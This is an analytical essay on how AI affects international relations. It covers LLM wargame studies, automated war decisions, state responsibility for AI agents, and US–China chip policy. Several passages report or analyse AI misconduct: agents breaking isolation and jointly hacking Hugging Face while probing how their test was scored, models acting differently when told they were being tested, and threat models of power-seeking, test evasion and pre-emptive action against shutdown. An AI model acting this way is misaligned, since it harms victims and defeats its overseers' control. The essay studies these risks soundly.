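The most valuable guarantee may be to keep people in jobs where refusing an order matters most, especially in the police, the courts and the army. Rivalry with other states gives governments little reason to replace human police and judges, since they do not fight foreign armies. Governments have much more reason to automate the army, but whoever commands an automated army built for foreign wars could also send it into the country's own capital.

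## Could AI systems become decision-makers or actors in their own right?

When a general sends robot soldiers into his own capital, the machines carry out a decision that a human made. AI could take a larger role in decisions in three ways. Leaders could follow the advice of AI systems. Governments could delegate some decisions to machines, such as when to return fire. Or a system could pursue aims that no government gave it. Existing theories can accommodate the first two possibilities because a state is still responsible for its advisers and weapons, but they have no obvious place for a machine with its own aims.

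### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave as national leaders or advisers in invented crises. The best-known early experiments used models that companies have long since replaced. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models each run eight invented countries, and scored the countries' actions on a scale from de-escalation to nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

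The same year, in *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and more than a hundred national-security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. Changes to the scenario altered the models' choices considerably, but describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made little difference.

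Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate contest in which three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, on a ladder adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn's 1965 version. To imitate accidents, the software sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one and notified only the side that had taken it.

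In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to that level. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options for making a concession.

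In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and it lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of them. A government that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it almost always avoids force.

But the rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a model playing to win had little reason to concede. The lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence of what the same models would advise if backing down could also bring a good result.

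A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In half the scenarios, the models had to say how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate in a crisis. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers to these scenarios, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

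Part of the difference arises because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games contained about 31 choices each. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it (1 − 0.98^31). Reaching 95 percent would require a chance of about 9 percent per choice. The remaining difference probably comes from the setting. Payne's models could lose the game and faced an opponent that fought back, while the other models answered one question at a time and were not shown the consequences.

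The most useful result from Jensen and colleagues may be that the models' advice was unstable. They asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The advice also depended on the country. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, since their doctrines differ. In a sample of explanations, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

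### What the simulations cannot show

A model may behave differently outside a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and varied the forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. Half the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding it lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on the score for 17 of the models when the sentence was absent, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 when it was included.

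This doesn't prove that the models were deceiving anyone, and Chupilkin does not claim it. But a defence ministry that bought a model based on such a test could find that its advice is more warlike in use than it was in the test. The language used can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, and all of Payne's games were in English.

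None of these experiments includes a government. A real leader would also hear from generals, diplomats and allies, and could ask for more information or wait. A ministry would give its model secret documents and special instructions, which might make it more or less cautious. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether human experts would agree more often than the models did. The simulations are good evidence that a model's advice can be unreliable, but little evidence of what a government would do with that advice.

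### AI and the decision to go to war

Most writing on military AI deals with weapons and the choice of targets once a war has begun. Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard study the earlier decision whether to fight. In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), they set superintelligence aside and consider what existing systems could do.

AI could enter military decisions in two ways. A *decision-support system* predicts what an enemy will do or recommends a response, and people make the final choice. In *automated self-defence*, a machine responds without waiting for people to decide. This could start a war that no leader had chosen if underwater drones from two navies reacted to each other until they were exchanging fire, or if software answered a cyberattack with one of its own.

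Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in decisions about going to war "imminent and inevitable". They point out that intelligence agencies already use it to collect and analyse information, and that contractors working with American special forces have tested systems for predicting attacks. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed to supply models for American defence or intelligence work. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and four Silicon Valley executives became lieutenant colonels in the US Army that June. This is strong evidence that companies want to sell such tools and that armed forces want to buy them, but weaker evidence that a president will consult one before going to war, so "inevitable" is too strong.

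Their main worry is that leaders will trust AI systems too much. People tend to accept a computer's output, which is called automation bias, and a model that writes like a thoughtful colleague makes this worse. A leader may think the system has weighed the ethics of a war when it has only produced a likely sequence of words, and may also feel less responsible for the result.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. These commitments rule out the most dangerous kind of delegation, but not situations where people have little control in practice. A president with six minutes to decide, who sees only the options an AI system has prepared, would still meet the commitment by approving one of them.

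States might still delegate deliberately, because a machine can make a threat more believable. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats seemed more credible because fewer people could back out of them. Delegation would then help states commit to their threats, but it would also make accidents more likely. Suppose two rivals each have a warning system with a 1 percent chance of a serious false alarm each year. If both respond automatically, the chance of an accidental clash over twenty years is about 33 percent. If human officers catch nine out of ten false alarms, the chance falls to about 4 percent.

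### Would states become more rational?

Much of the theory in earlier sections, including the bargaining model of war, treats a state as a single actor that knows what it wants and chooses the best way to get it. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), the classic attack on this assumption, showed that much of what the two superpowers did in the Cuban missile crisis came from the routines of large organisations and from bargaining among officials with different interests.

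AI could make the assumption that states are unitary, rational actors more accurate. A system that read every cable and gave every ministry the same assessment would make it harder for officials to hide bad news. Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgement. But they cite Payne's older argument that a machine built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided, because it could not have imagined itself in Khrushchev's position.

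Current models fail a simpler test of rationality because they can give different answers to the same question. Officials could exploit this. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time and each answer is independent, a hawkish adviser who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8^5). The adviser can then present it to the president as the model's recommendation. A rival ministry could use a different model to support the opposite policy. Used this way, AI gives competing parts of a government better arguments without making the state more united.

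Payne argues that his results challenge Waltz and Mearsheimer, who expect states in similar positions to behave alike. In the same alliance crisis, Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. The study had only 21 games, so one pairing in one scenario is weak evidence. Still, if states came to rely heavily on AI advice, analysts would have to know which model a government used as well as how many missiles it had. The assumption that states are unitary rational actors is therefore weaker for now. It would become stronger only if a government handed most of its decisions to one consistent system, and the government would then depend on that system having the aims it intended.

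### When a company's agents break in

The clearest recent case of AI systems acting without permission came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that August. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that more than half of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

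Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It later published a technical report and paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, Axios reported. So the company that ran the agents had to account for their actions to its victim, the public and its country's legislature.

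No government had ordered the attack, and OpenAI had not authorised it. But the agents were still working on a task their developer had set, and they showed no sign of seeking territory, money or power. The case is good evidence that agents can cooperate in ways their owner has forbidden, but only weak evidence that they have political aims.

Because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, the case was mainly a matter for American law. An intrusion across a border raises harder questions, especially if the target belongs to a government. An agent that enters a public health portal such as Australia's Medicare system without permission gets past a border that the state is supposed to control. In Krasner's terms, the country loses some interdependence sovereignty but keeps its Vattelian sovereignty unless somebody uses the access to dictate policy.

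Lawyers use the word "sovereignty" more narrowly. In general, only a state can violate another state's sovereignty, and a private intruder commits an ordinary crime. Governments also disagree about how serious an intrusion must be to violate sovereignty. France declared in 2019 that a state's cyberattack on French systems breaches its sovereignty. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no such specific rule, and that the law forbids coercive intervention in another state's affairs.

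The usual guide to whether any state is responsible for an AI agent's actions is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They do not mention AI, but they apply to it fairly easily because responsibility under them depends on who was acting for the state.

| Who runs the agent | Is a state responsible for the break-in? |
|---|---|
| An army or intelligence service | Yes, even if the agent exceeded its instructions |
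| A company using official powers that the law has given it | Yes, while it acts in that role |
| A company that a state directs or controls in the operation | Yes |
| A company acting for itself | No, unless the state later adopts the act as its own |
| Nobody, because the agent has escaped | Probably not |

A government would not be responsible for what an AI company does just because it regulates or pays the company. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but was not responsible for all their conduct because it had not controlled their operations.

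A state can also be at fault for failing to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, the same court held Albania responsible for damage to two British warships from mines in its waters. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but it must have known about them and gave no warning. By analogy, a government might be liable if it knew an agent was attacking foreign hospitals from data centres on its soil and did nothing. States disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. After July 2026 no government can easily claim to be unaware that agents might break out of a test, but awareness of that general risk doesn't show that a government knew about a particular attack.

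A country could suffer serious harm from an AI agent without any state being legally responsible. It could sue or prosecute the company behind the agent under its own law, though a criminal conviction usually requires a person who intended the act. It could not lawfully take countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation, against a state that had done nothing wrong. This gives the victim's government a reason to claim that the company was secretly working for its home government, which could turn an accident into a dispute between states.

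### Could an AI system be a political power?

In *Genesis* (2024), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie raise the possibility that AI systems could become independent political entities. The idea has some precedent, because states already bargain with bodies they do not recognise as states. In 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban that explicitly did not recognise the group as a state. The United States negotiated because it could not end the war on acceptable terms without the Taliban.

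By this standard, an AI system would become a political power if it had lasting aims and controlled resources that nobody could easily take away, and if governments found it easier to negotiate with it than to switch it off. It would not need legal recognition or consciousness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fell far short of this standard because OpenAI owned the machines they ran on.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain how a more capable system might meet all three conditions. They repeat a suggestion by Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk that an AI could send its code and engineering instructions to governments with little to lose, and promise to help them towards world domination. Such a system would exploit anarchy, since no higher authority could order every government to act together, and if one country shut the system down, another could shelter it.

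### Superintelligence as the ruler

Rendall and colleagues point out that international relations scholars have mostly studied AI limited to particular tasks. A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy, but they warn that an uncontrolled superintelligence "might itself become the hierarch".

They argue that developers reward a model for behaviour that stands in for what they really want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training also reveals little about a model's goals, because many different goals can produce it. A model with the wrong goal might reveal it only in conditions its developers never tested. Tests are a weaker safeguard than they look, because advanced models can often detect them.

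Waltz reasons from states' wish to survive, and a similar argument can be made about AI systems. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has more resources and power. Pursuing these could bring it into conflict with people even if it didn't hate them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer whose dam project floods an anthill.

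Competition between states could favour such systems. Governments want AI that serves their own interests, and governments that don't seek power risk losing influence to those that do. A race also leaves less time for safety research and makes governments more secretive. If several projects disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide for everyone. States that build powerful AI to protect themselves under anarchy could therefore create a system that ends anarchy.

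The argument does not show that losing control of an AI would mean living under its rule. Hierarchy requires subjects who obey. A superintelligence that pursued its own goals with no concern for the harm to people would destroy the states system without governing anyone. It would become a ruler only if it had some use for human obedience, for instance because it still needed people to run mines and power stations. If several uncontrolled systems emerged together, none might be able to command the others, in which case there would be no singleton and anarchy would continue with AI systems as its members.

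The argument that AI systems would seek power also applies mainly to those with large and lasting aims. An AI that only has to finish a tax return by Friday has little to gain from controlling the world. How far developers go in building systems with longer-term aims will depend partly on commercial incentives, and companies already sell agents that work for hours.

### Would AI and humanity go to war?

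In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to conflict between AI and humanity. He considers AI with roughly human abilities, which could neither ignore people nor easily defeat them. Both sides would lose by fighting, so they should prefer a deal, as two states should. Goldstein argues that the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially severe in this case.

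One obstacle is that people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to read its intentions from its inner workings, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts. Another is the commitment problem. An AI's abilities could jump suddenly, so people would be in the position of the declining state in the earlier example, which fights now because its rival cannot promise to stay moderate later. The two sides would also lack shared customs for limiting a conflict, such as the understanding between states that a fight can stop at a river or short of nuclear weapons.

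Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Suppose each side values peaceful coexistence at 10, acting first at 6, and being surprised by the other at 0. Holding back is then the better choice for each side only if it thinks the other is more than 60 percent likely to do the same. If people put that chance at 50 percent, they will shut the AI down even though they would prefer to coexist. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to act first, even if it had no quarrel with them before.

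To address these obstacles, Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping how quickly they grow, designing AI systems to resemble people, and letting them take part in democratic politics. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), he and Peter Salib also proposed giving AI systems the right to hold property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose from conflict. Measurement and caps would be useful even if Goldstein is wrong about the danger. Property and political rights are riskier, because they would give a system with bad aims more resources and influence.

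### Reasons for doubt

James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 percent or more, but these are informed guesses about something nobody has observed.

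Erskine and Miller reject the idea that AI systems could become decision-makers or actors in their own right. In their view, language models only imitate deliberation and understanding, and the danger comes from leaders who hand decisions over to these models. They may be right that the models don't deliberate or understand, but this matters less than it seems, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did damage whether or not they understood what they were doing.

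Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more practical objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that an intelligent system gains power over the world only as people connect it to money, machines and weapons. They expect organisations to do this slowly, after the system has proved reliable in less important work. Ordinary precautions such as audits, access limits and automatic cut-offs could then keep it under control. The events of July 2026 support both sides. The precautions failed at OpenAI, a leading company, during a test designed to be safe, but the company regained control within days of identifying its agents. The same precautions might not work against a system much better than people at hacking and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system will appear suddenly, so the disagreement is largely about speed.

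Rivalry gives governments a reason to skip the slow trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, especially in their armed forces. But unlike in most arms races, states also share an interest in keeping each other's AI under control, because no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues therefore want the United States to share its safety research with China. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a method that makes AI follow orders reliably would also make a rival's AI more useful in war, whereas a permissive action link does not make a warhead more powerful.

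## Which theories of international relations explain these changes best?

Whether a government would share safety research with its rival depends on what drives states, and the schools of international relations disagree about that. To compare them, suppose a nuclear-armed state builds AGI while its nearest rival, also nuclear-armed, is two years behind, and both governments know this.

### Five forecasts

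| School | Rivals | Allies | Institutions | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural realism | Arm, spy, sabotage and pool resources | Arm themselves or lean towards the weaker side | The leader ignores any that restrict it | The leader helps its rival catch up |
| Liberal institutionalism | Bargain for access and inspections | Use existing bodies to get a share | Survive because they supply information | States with shared interests and good inspections still cannot agree |
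| Constructivism | React according to whether they see the leader as an enemy | Stay close if they see a friend | Reflect shared ideas about what AI is | The leader's friends and enemies react alike |
| English School | Demand consultation and protest at broken rules | Accept a leader that keeps the rules | Great powers claim special duties | The leader breaks rules and offers no excuse |
| Republican security theory | Seek limits that bind both sides | Seek a say in how the leader uses AI | Matter inside the leading state as well as between states | Unchecked power lasts for years and harms nobody's freedom or safety |

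Structural realists assume that anarchy is constant and treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive. Waltz expected lesser states to join the weaker side if they were free to choose. Institutionalists also assume that anarchy is constant, but they think states will accept deals that benefit everyone. Their forecast is the most sensitive to how far ahead the leading state is in AI, because a rival that expects to be powerless in two years has little reason to trust an agreement.

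Constructivists assume that weapons and wealth have no meaning until people interpret them. Wendt observed that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones. The English School assumes that states form a society. Bull counted the special role of the great powers among that society's institutions, alongside diplomacy and international law, so we would expect a state with AGI to claim duties to match its power.

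Republican security theory, the tradition behind Deudney's negarchy, assumes that people are in danger both when nobody rules and when a ruler is too strong to resist. Of the theories considered here, it focuses most on who commands the AGI inside the leading state. But it is better at identifying safe arrangements than at predicting whether governments will choose them, so its row in the table is partly advice rather than prediction.

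### Would a state sell its rival advanced chips?

Realists expect states to guard relative gains by refusing a profitable deal if a rival would gain more from it. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed a state's utility from a deal as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favour. If the United States gains 2 from a sale of AI chips and China gains 6, the sale's utility to the United States is 2 − 4k. The United States should therefore refuse if k is above 0.5, and k should be high if AGI might be at stake.

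The United States approved such sales anyway. In 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover and let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, which dismayed national-security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In December Trump said approved Chinese customers could also buy the more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

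The conditions fit realism better, since a government that sells its rival limited numbers of older chips may still be protecting its lead. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains that shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. The H200 was also two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump later suggested China might be able to buy the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

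Selling can even reduce the rival's relative gain. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China more reason to make its own. Suppose Chinese factories could supply chips worth 5 to China if the United States refused to sell. Refusing would then be worth −5k to the United States, which is less than the 2 − 4k from selling, however much it fears China. If Chinese factories could supply chips worth only 1, refusing would be better whenever k was above two thirds. The sales therefore count against realism only if China had no good substitute.

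The evidence about substitutes for foreign chips is mixed. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use domestic chips, which fits Waltz's view that states fear dependence. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland in November 2026. But on 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, so he evidently did not think domestic chips were good enough.

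The speed of the reversals is a bigger problem for structural realism. Washington loosened its controls in December 2025 and tightened them eleven months later. The next day Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping even the chips it was allowed to sell. The distribution of power did not shift back and forth in that time. Lobbying and divisions inside the administration seem to explain more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months pressing for the sales, and an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* attributes the latest restrictions to those divisions.

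Waltz would answer that his theory is meant to explain long-run patterns among states, and that explaining one government's particular decisions requires a different theory. That is fair, but it limits the theory's use here, because a two-year lead in AI could end before any long-run pattern appeared.

### What did allies and institutions do?

When Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, the European Union and Britain appealed to Washington rather than turning to China. European governments also want more chips and data centres of their own. Political scientists call this hedging, which means reducing dependence on a strong partner while staying on good terms with it. Waltz's expectation that lesser states will join the weaker side fits this behaviour poorly. Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) amends that theory, arguing that states balance against threats rather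 than power alone. This fits better, since Europeans see Washington more as unreliable than as a danger to their survival.

Southeast Asia is a harder test. Chinese companies have trained models on American chips in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, so those countries could do business with both powers. The November rule covers chip shipments to all three, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. If these countries respond by filling their data centres with Chinese chips, American pressure will have pushed them towards China, the weaker side, as Waltz would predict.

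Institutionalists can point to the three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, these produced a Board of Trade, a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods, a promise to communicate better about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. But Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which describes a friendship between leaders. An institution in Keohane's sense should keep working after they leave office.

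That test may come early, because Trump's party lost control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. One analyst told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. Theorists of republican security would find the result partly reassuring, since voters could still restrain the US government, which has legal authority over the strongest AI companies. The result also makes US promises to China harder to keep.

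In Shenzhen the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. The English School expects great powers to adopt rules of this kind. But the two governments described the rule differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke of "SI", for superintelligence, while China's state news agency wrote that Xi wanted to keep "AI" under human control. Two months earlier the White House had announced that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is small, but a constructivist would doubt that two governments share a rule if they have not settled what it covers.

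### Is there a race to superintelligence?

The "AI race" is a good test of constructivism, because the story of a race may have helped create the behaviour it describes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies are racing one another to AGI and that China is not in that race. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later judgement that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

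Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based on a paper its writer co-wrote, dates American fears to 2017, when China announced its aim to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's submission for Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules.

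Evidence about China's aims matters more than who profits from a claim, because people who profit from it can still be right. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, concentrates on spreading the technology through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says in part of one sentence that China will explore ways to develop AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. But a commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the same Chinese phrase has appeared in plans since 2017 and may mean only "general-purpose AI".

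Other evidence suggests more ambition. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, interprets the plan's goal as making China the world's dominant technological power. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese companies have spent far less on it than American ones, but US export controls limit the chips they can buy, so they may lack the means rather than the interest.

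Much of the disagreement comes from confusing general competition over AI with a race to superintelligence. The United States and China both want to lead in AI and profit from it. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls that competition real but questions the belief that whoever builds AGI first wins for good. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. Such a race would require it to concentrate computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted effort to do so. A government in such a race would also be unlikely to leave 600,000 advanced chips in Hong Kong or let its companies publish their best models. Beijing might be building its own chip industry first to prepare for a longer race, so this evidence is strong about the present but weaker about the 2030s.

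The evidence for constructivism is mixed. Officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance, so they tried to cut China off from advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that view. Sriram Krishnan, one of these advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and the administration set out to spread American technology as widely as possible. The relative capabilities of the United States and China had changed much less than the policy, which suggests that beliefs about AGI mattered.

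But the idea of a race with China did very little to decide policy on chips. Both administrations wanted to beat China. Anthropic and Nvidia both cited the competition, Anthropic to ask for tighter export controls and Nvidia to ask for looser ones. The idea seems to have affected domestic regulation more consistently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race led American politicians to give up rules on AI.

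Talk of a race could still lead to one. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that Washington's talk of a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. If enough Chinese officials concluded that the United States was racing to dominate them, they would have good reason to race too. A realist would call this an ordinary security dilemma. Evidence that Chinese policy hardens when American rhetoric does would support constructivism, while evidence that it changes only when an American system gives a visible military advantage would support realism.

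### What surveys of the field find

Few scholars have put these theories to such tests. In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, a 2024 review of the research, Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark finds four main themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Much of the work on the balance of power simply adds AI to concepts from structural realism. She also identifies newer research that rethinks what technology is, looks beyond the idea of an arms race, and examines a wider range of actors. The chip sales show why the wider range matters, since a theory that treats the United States as a single actor leaves out Nvidia.

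Amelia Arsenault (2023) makes a related complaint about *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, a book by Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala that covers the schools of theory one by one. She credits its ambition but thinks it mentions the field's core concepts without discussing whether AI changes them. Its chapter on realism measures an "AI balance of power" by innovation scores, patents and technology exports. Arsenault objects that patents differ greatly in importance and that software is much harder to count than weapons. The chapter also doesn't discuss whether autonomous systems could become actors themselves. Arsenault accepted in 2023 that AI could not act beyond its programmed instructions, a view that is harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

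Ndzendze and Marwala conclude that no single school is enough and that scholars should combine them. This is reasonable, but without a rule for choosing among the theories, scholars can pick whichever one fits after the event. The choice could depend on the size of the lead and what governments believe about it. Institutionalism is most useful while neither side expects to win outright. Once both believe that a lead will be decisive, structural realism explains the danger better, because neither can rely on the other's promises. Constructivism helps to explain how governments reach that belief, and the English School helps to explain whether other states accept the leader's authority. If one state did gain a decisive advantage, republican security theory would be the best guide. No other state could balance against it, so its internal checks would matter most.

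### Is complexity replacing anarchy?

Daniel Drezner of Tufts University's Fletcher School raises a more basic doubt in *The Future of International Relations Theory?*, where he asks whether world politics is moving from "a world defined by anarchy to a world defined by complexity". Realists and many other theorists assume that the system tends towards equilibrium. But if states, companies and ecosystems have become so entangled that small events spread unpredictably, there may be no equilibrium to return to. Drezner suggests that scholars might need AI to find patterns in such a system, though he says he doesn't really think he is right.

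The June shutdown of Anthropic's models looks like an example of complexity, since a discovery by one company's researchers soon led European officials to negotiate with the White House. But the episode also shows anarchy, because the Europeans had no higher authority to appeal to. Complexity describes how events spread rather than who can give orders, so it can easily coexist with anarchy.

Complexity is a greater threat to the balance of power. Drezner borrows the term hysteresis for a system that does not return to its earlier state after a shock. A two-year lead in AGI would have this effect if the leader used it to claim resources in space, as Forethought describes. Other states that balanced against the leader might then catch up in technology but not in power.

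### Technology as destiny

Bode distinguishes two common views of technology in this research. On the instrumental view, technology is a neutral tool that states use for their own ends. On the determinist view, it develops by its own logic, and states can only adapt. Many AGI forecasts rest on the determinist view without defending it. They start from a date for superintelligence and then predict how governments will respond, as if governments could not affect the date.

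Past and recent events give reasons for doubt. China had gunpowder centuries before Europe did and remained an empire for most of that time. In 2026 export rules repeatedly changed who could buy which chips, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that calling AI's present course inevitable makes it harder to contest, and that the idea of an arms race with China helps American companies win government support.

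The determinists' one good argument is that mutual distrust can keep the technology advancing even if every government would prefer a slower pace. But in that case rivalry is driving the advance, and an agreement that both sides could verify would change the result.

### Reasoning about unknown capabilities

Scholars also have to reason about systems that nobody can describe. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as speculative science fiction. Rendall and colleagues take superintelligence seriously, but they compare people wondering whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

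This makes theories very hard to test. A structural realist can predict that rivals will resist the leading state if their nuclear weapons would survive an attack, and submit if those weapons would not. If the forecaster is free to choose what the AI can do, either outcome confirms the theory. The physical limits on superintelligence that Fearon describes rule out some possibilities. For the rest, forecasters can make their claims testable by naming the capability, such as finding 99.9 percent of a rival's missile launchers, and saying what they expect governments to do if a state acquires it.

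Even the two-year lead in the case above could be a larger or smaller advantage than it sounds. If AI research tripled in speed, a rival two years behind would be behind by six years of progress at today's pace. But if the leader's army needed three years to put its new systems to use and the rival's needed only one, both would be ready at the same time.
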